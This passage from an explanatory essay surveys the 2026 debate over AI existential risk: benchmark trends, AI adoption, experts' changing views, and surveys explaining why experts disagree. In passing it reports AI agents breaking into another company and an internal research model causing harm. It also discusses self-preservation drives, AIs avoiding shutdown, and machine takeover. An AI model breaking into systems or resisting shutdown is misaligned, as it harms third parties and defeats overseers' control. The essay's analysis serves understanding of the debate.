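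Progress is still uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, ranks Astra first overall with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra trails by three points, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI gives Astra 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A failure rate of more than a quarter is compatible with the 2025 joint statement's forecast that AI might still be unreliable at everyday tasks in 2029.

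Forecasters rely most on METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take over tasks that an AI system completes half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon therefore fails about half the time on tasks that take people an hour. In its 2025 summary of the paper, METR said that capabilities were clearly rising fast in some sense, but that it was unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it said that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit the best models had already reached. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

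The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the most detailed case against extrapolating from this measure. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, compares it with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff gave to AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, METR's chart gives a task length of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. On the companies' real work, AI reached that success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google.

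The choice of success rate makes a large difference, as the table below shows under the simplifying assumption that a system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Only the middle column contains reported figures.

| | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success | Task length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview | 12 hours | 4 hours | 11 minutes |
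| Real tasks at OpenAI | 50 minutes | 16 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Real tasks at Google | 28 minutes | 9 minutes | 24 seconds |

A proponent who quotes the 12 hours and a skeptic who quotes the 11 minutes could be describing the same system. A system that succeeds half the time is very useful to a mathematician who can reliably check proofs, because she can throw away the failures. The last column matters more to a hospital that can't check every answer.

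Part of the gap between the benchmark and real work comes from how METR times its tasks. It uses people with general programming skill, while a specialist who already knows the code might be as much as ten times faster. Naam says that estimates derived from Epoch's index exceed the real figures by 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Even if specialists were ten times faster, a gap of three or four times would remain, or about two doublings. Forecasters who expect a doubling every few months could call that a short delay. Naam answers that the real figure at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than they predicted, so the gap is widening. Five months of data from one company is limited evidence, but it does describe work that the company needed done.

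His evidence counts against the predicted dates, and so mainly against Kokotajlo's forecasts. It doesn't support LeCun's stronger claim that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. LeCun's bet that these models will disappear runs until June 2028, and companies are still building their leading products on them.

### How fast people and firms take it up

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would spread slowly through the economy even if its abilities grew quickly. The best American figures fit this so far. The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on answers to the same US Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would be using it in a little under five years.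 These figures don't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

Large companies have moved faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were extending their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Alexander's point about bold users helps explain the growing use of agents, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the slow redesign of organizations helps explain why the share reporting an effect on profit did not rise.

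The same pattern appears in more detail in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At the top of that range, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users. A proponent could reply that 30 per cent more software is a big change for a technology this new, and that firms have had little time to adapt. Both readings are reasonable, and figures from 2028 or 2030 will help more in choosing between them than today's.

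Stock prices are poor evidence on this question because they reflect what investors expect firms to do, and investors have bet too early on good technologies before. When Anthropic went public in November, investors valued it at $2 trillion on its first day, but the value soon settled at around $1.3 trillion.

Use of AI inside the AI companies matters more to the argument about existential risk than use by other firms. METR studied Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. It judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. Naam reports this, but also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the increase. He complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, which leaves outsiders unable to judge between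 the two explanations. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

The July incident also shows a gap in the argument from slow diffusion. OpenAI says a model it used only for internal research was mainly responsible, so the harm came before any customer had adopted the model. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected the risks of AI to come mostly from deployment. They could answer that giving a model access to computers is a kind of deployment, and that the limits on access they recommended would have helped. That answer is sensible, but it means slow adoption by hospitals and law firms doesn't protect against accidents inside the companies that build AI.

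### Who has changed a view

Few of the main debaters have switched sides, but several people have publicly changed their positions. Amodei already believed that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the last few months had convinced him that spending more on safety was not enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Altman has joined the call for a slowdown, arguing that companies lack adequate safeguards for their most capable systems.

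In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls the halt Yudkowsky wants infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, along with speed limits on self-improvement. In September, Narayanan had already come to support regulating fully autonomous self-improvement.

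Cotra, the AI forecaster who had discussed the limits on progress with Narayanan, was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the Hugging Face attack had surprised her, and called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". She was already worried about AI and studies such behaviour professionally, so her surprise suggests that the proponents' own forecasts had been too mild in this respect.

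Others have become less worried, or have shifted in both directions. Kokotajlo pushed his forecast dates back in 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Bengio has become more confident in Scientist AI, but not in the people who would have to adopt it. In November he was still warning that "we're racing towards huge dangers", which CBS News quoted in its headline.

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents. In Seoul, he said that companies can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This seems inconsistent with his claim in February that such models are intrinsically unsafe, and with his long-standing argument that some prompt will always get around their training. He may mean that fine-tuning is good enough for systems he considers too weak to do much harm.

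## Surveys and explanations of why the experts disagree

The incidents of 2026 left LeCun unworried but surprised Cotra, who was already worried. Both knew roughly what had happened, so the facts alone can't explain why they reacted so differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for an explanation by surveying 111 people who work on AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.)

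### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent replied. Most of the 1,090 had written papers for the NeurIPS conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme on AI safety, which also funded the survey. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked on AI safety.

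Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read one of four short passages, and rated the statements again. The table gives some of the ratings from before they read the passage.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
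|---|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

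Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree with the first three statements and wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to agree with the last two. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a middle position is hard to find, but the clusters overlap a good deal. If 43 per cent think people overstate the risks and 77 per cent think researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 per cent must hold both views, which is fairly close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own position.

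Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent "had heard of" the term, which understates how many had.

The sample was small, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Nobody seems to have asked a larger or more recent sample the same questions about familiarity.

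### What other surveys and interviews add

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), asking what one thing worried them most about AI. Existential risk was named by 3 per cent, malicious use by 11 per cent and misinformation by 9 per cent. The paper concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

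That conclusion is too strong, because people can take a risk seriously without it being their greatest worry. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. On one version of the question, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16 per cent.

While an open question elicits what comes to mind first, a direct one may suggest a danger that respondents had hardly considered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in a survey because he thought many of the questions assumed the proponents' perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

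Experts also disagree when they choose from a list of risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks that most concerned them from a list of 24. Only 27 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments instead of opinions. They used language models to break guests' statements about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, and compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. About 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about present facts and 11 per cent about values.

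They compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a failure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a similar split among forecasters, some of whom expected warning events to make governments act before an AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

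Koçak and colleagues show where the arguments diverge but make no claim about why the speakers hold their views. This leaves unexplained why two people can look at the same history of computing and expect different futures.

### Unfamiliarity with the other side's ideas

Field suggests that some skeptics never encountered the proponents' ideas, rather than considering and rejecting them. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

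Part of that gap may come from the safety researchers. About 26 respondents knew the term, and four of them trusted the off switch. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers and none of them trusted it, the figure for the other 16 would be 25 per cent. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" was only weakly linked to thinking that people overstate the risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

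Field tested this more directly with the four passages, which included one by Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None had a statistically significant effect on opinions, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a clearer result from Harvard, where Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, gave a talk and answered objections. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate of the risk. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. But newcomers and experts had given similar estimates before the talk, which is hard to explain if people are unworried because they don't know the arguments. The audience had also chosen to attend,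 and Soares co-wrote the study.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't explain every expert's skepticism. LeCun restated Russell's coffee argument accurately in 2019 and rejected it. Thorstad has analysed instrumental convergence more carefully than most proponents have, and he isn't persuaded either. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is also different from accepting the idea, since 51 per cent of Field's respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

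The same explanation can count against proponents. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew somewhat less about machine learning than the other respondents, so a skeptic could say they are afraid because they don't know how the systems work. This wouldn't explain why Hinton and Bengio are worried, since both are experts in machine learning.

### Different standards of evidence

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied what happens when both sides know the arguments. It had 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spend eight weeks reading and talking to each other. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that both groups learned to summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's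 fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics doubted were useful for forecasting. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires four steps. If each step has a 67 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the risk is about 20 per cent, but if each has a 19 per cent chance, the risk is about 0.13 per cent. Moderate doubt at every step can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the groups.

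But the worried group also argued that survival requires many things to go right. If four things must go right, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the risk is about 19 per cent. Distrust of long arguments therefore favours the skeptics only if the case for danger, rather than the case for safety, depends on a long argument.

The skeptics said that real demonstrations would shift their views, such as a finding by METR that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. That standard is reasonable, but people don't always apply it evenly. LeCun saw AI agents break into another company and wasn't concerned, yet he trusts a safety design that nobody has tested on a machine with human-level ability. Mitchell asks proponents for evidence, but her own argument relies on a theory of the mind that she admits she can't prove. Proponents can be just as selective when they accept a thought experiment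 as evidence of danger but demand a proof of safety.

A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* calls the skeptics' attitude a conservative epistemology, meaning distrust of abstract arguments without relevant data. The commenter thinks many researchers will give a probability of extinction when asked but don't otherwise treat it as a possible outcome. This may be why the median researcher put the risk at 5 per cent while only 3 per cent named it as their main worry, though the difference between the questions could also explain that.

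### Who has to prove what

LeCun and Bengio each place the burden of proof on the other, but the burden can also be divided. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) explains that lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the court. A defendant who claims self-defence may have to produce some evidence of it, but the prosecution then has to persuade the court otherwise. Governments could similarly require proponents to produce evidence of a particular danger from AI, and then require the company to persuade a regulator that its system was safe. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) asks more of companies, arguing that developers must establish that their technology is safe throughout its working life and that safety researchers needn't show it is dangerous.

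*Big bang, low bar* defends the imbalance on the grounds that wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly preparing for one, so a warning needs less support than a reassurance. This is convincing for precautions with few downsides, such as incident reporting, but less so for restrictions that carry serious dangers of their own. LeCun fears that limits on open models would leave a few companies in control of AI, and if that control became permanent, it could be a catastrophe too. The low bar would then apply to both warnings, and people would have to compare how likely each catastrophe is.

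The burden of proof explains disagreements about policy better than disagreements about the size of the risk. A court has to reach a verdict even when it is unsure, but a forecaster can express doubt as a probability, such as 3 per cent. Nobody in the 2023 project had to prove anything, and the two groups' final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is close to certain, so he doesn't need a low standard of proof to make his case, and he and LeCun would still disagree about the risk even if they agreed on who had the burden of proof.

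### Interests and status

Accusations of commercial motive were common in the 2023 debates, and Field's figures give them a little support. Industry respondents were the most likely to say that people overstate the risks, and safety researchers, whose jobs depend on the risks, were by far the least likely. But the survey included fewer than 20 people from industry, and people also choose jobs that fit what they already believe.

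Reputation is at stake as well as money. A commenter on the 2023 project pointed out that if safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2 or 3 per cent. Machine learning researchers may instead feel pressure to appear unconcerned. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that they don't want to be the first to express alarm, so each looks calm while waiting for somebody else to speak.

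Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect conformity, but it could also be sensible, since a well-informed colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something relevant.

Commercial interest is a poor explanation of Mitchell's skepticism, because she works for a nonprofit research institute and has no AI company. It is also a poor explanation of Hinton's warnings, since he left Google. LeCun's case is a partial test of this explanation, because he kept his view of the risk after leaving Meta. His new company will benefit if language models prove to be a dead end, but he rejected the proponents' argument years before he founded it.

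### Debating in front of an audience

A speaker who wants votes has to persuade undecided listeners, not the opponent. The Harvard results suggest that people new to the subject are the easiest to persuade, so both sides have a reason to prefer a striking comparison to a careful answer. Byrnes's list shows the confusion that can result.

The 2023 project had no audience to win over, yet the disagreement hardly changed. Kapoor, Narayanan and Kokotajlo also wrote their joint statement without an audience, and they still disagreed about how soon strong AGI would come. The public debate format explains much of the confusion in these exchanges but little of the underlying disagreement.

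Researchers in other fields who work with their opponents often don't change their minds either. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such work had shifted anyone's beliefs, about 34 per cent said it had, 24 per cent said it hadn't, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer.

### Explaining a view and refuting it

All five explanations apply to both sides, so none of them can show which side is right. They also explain only why people hold their beliefs, and a belief can be true whatever led someone to it. For example, a skeptic may be unworried because she has never heard of instrumental convergence, but she would still be right if engineers found it easy to control advanced AI systems.

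An expert's motives matter to listeners who have to rely on his word, but not to those who have worked through an argument, such as the coffee example, for themselves. Someone who takes the risk seriously only because Hinton does, or dismisses it only because LeCun does, should ask what that expert stands to gain and how often he has been right.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* shows how to judge a view without asking about its holders' motives. It sets out a skeptical argument that AI could threaten humanity only through human failings, which people already have other good reasons to correct, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which machines take over. A proponent can accept both premises and still object that people may need far longer to correct carelessness and greed than companies need to build the machines.
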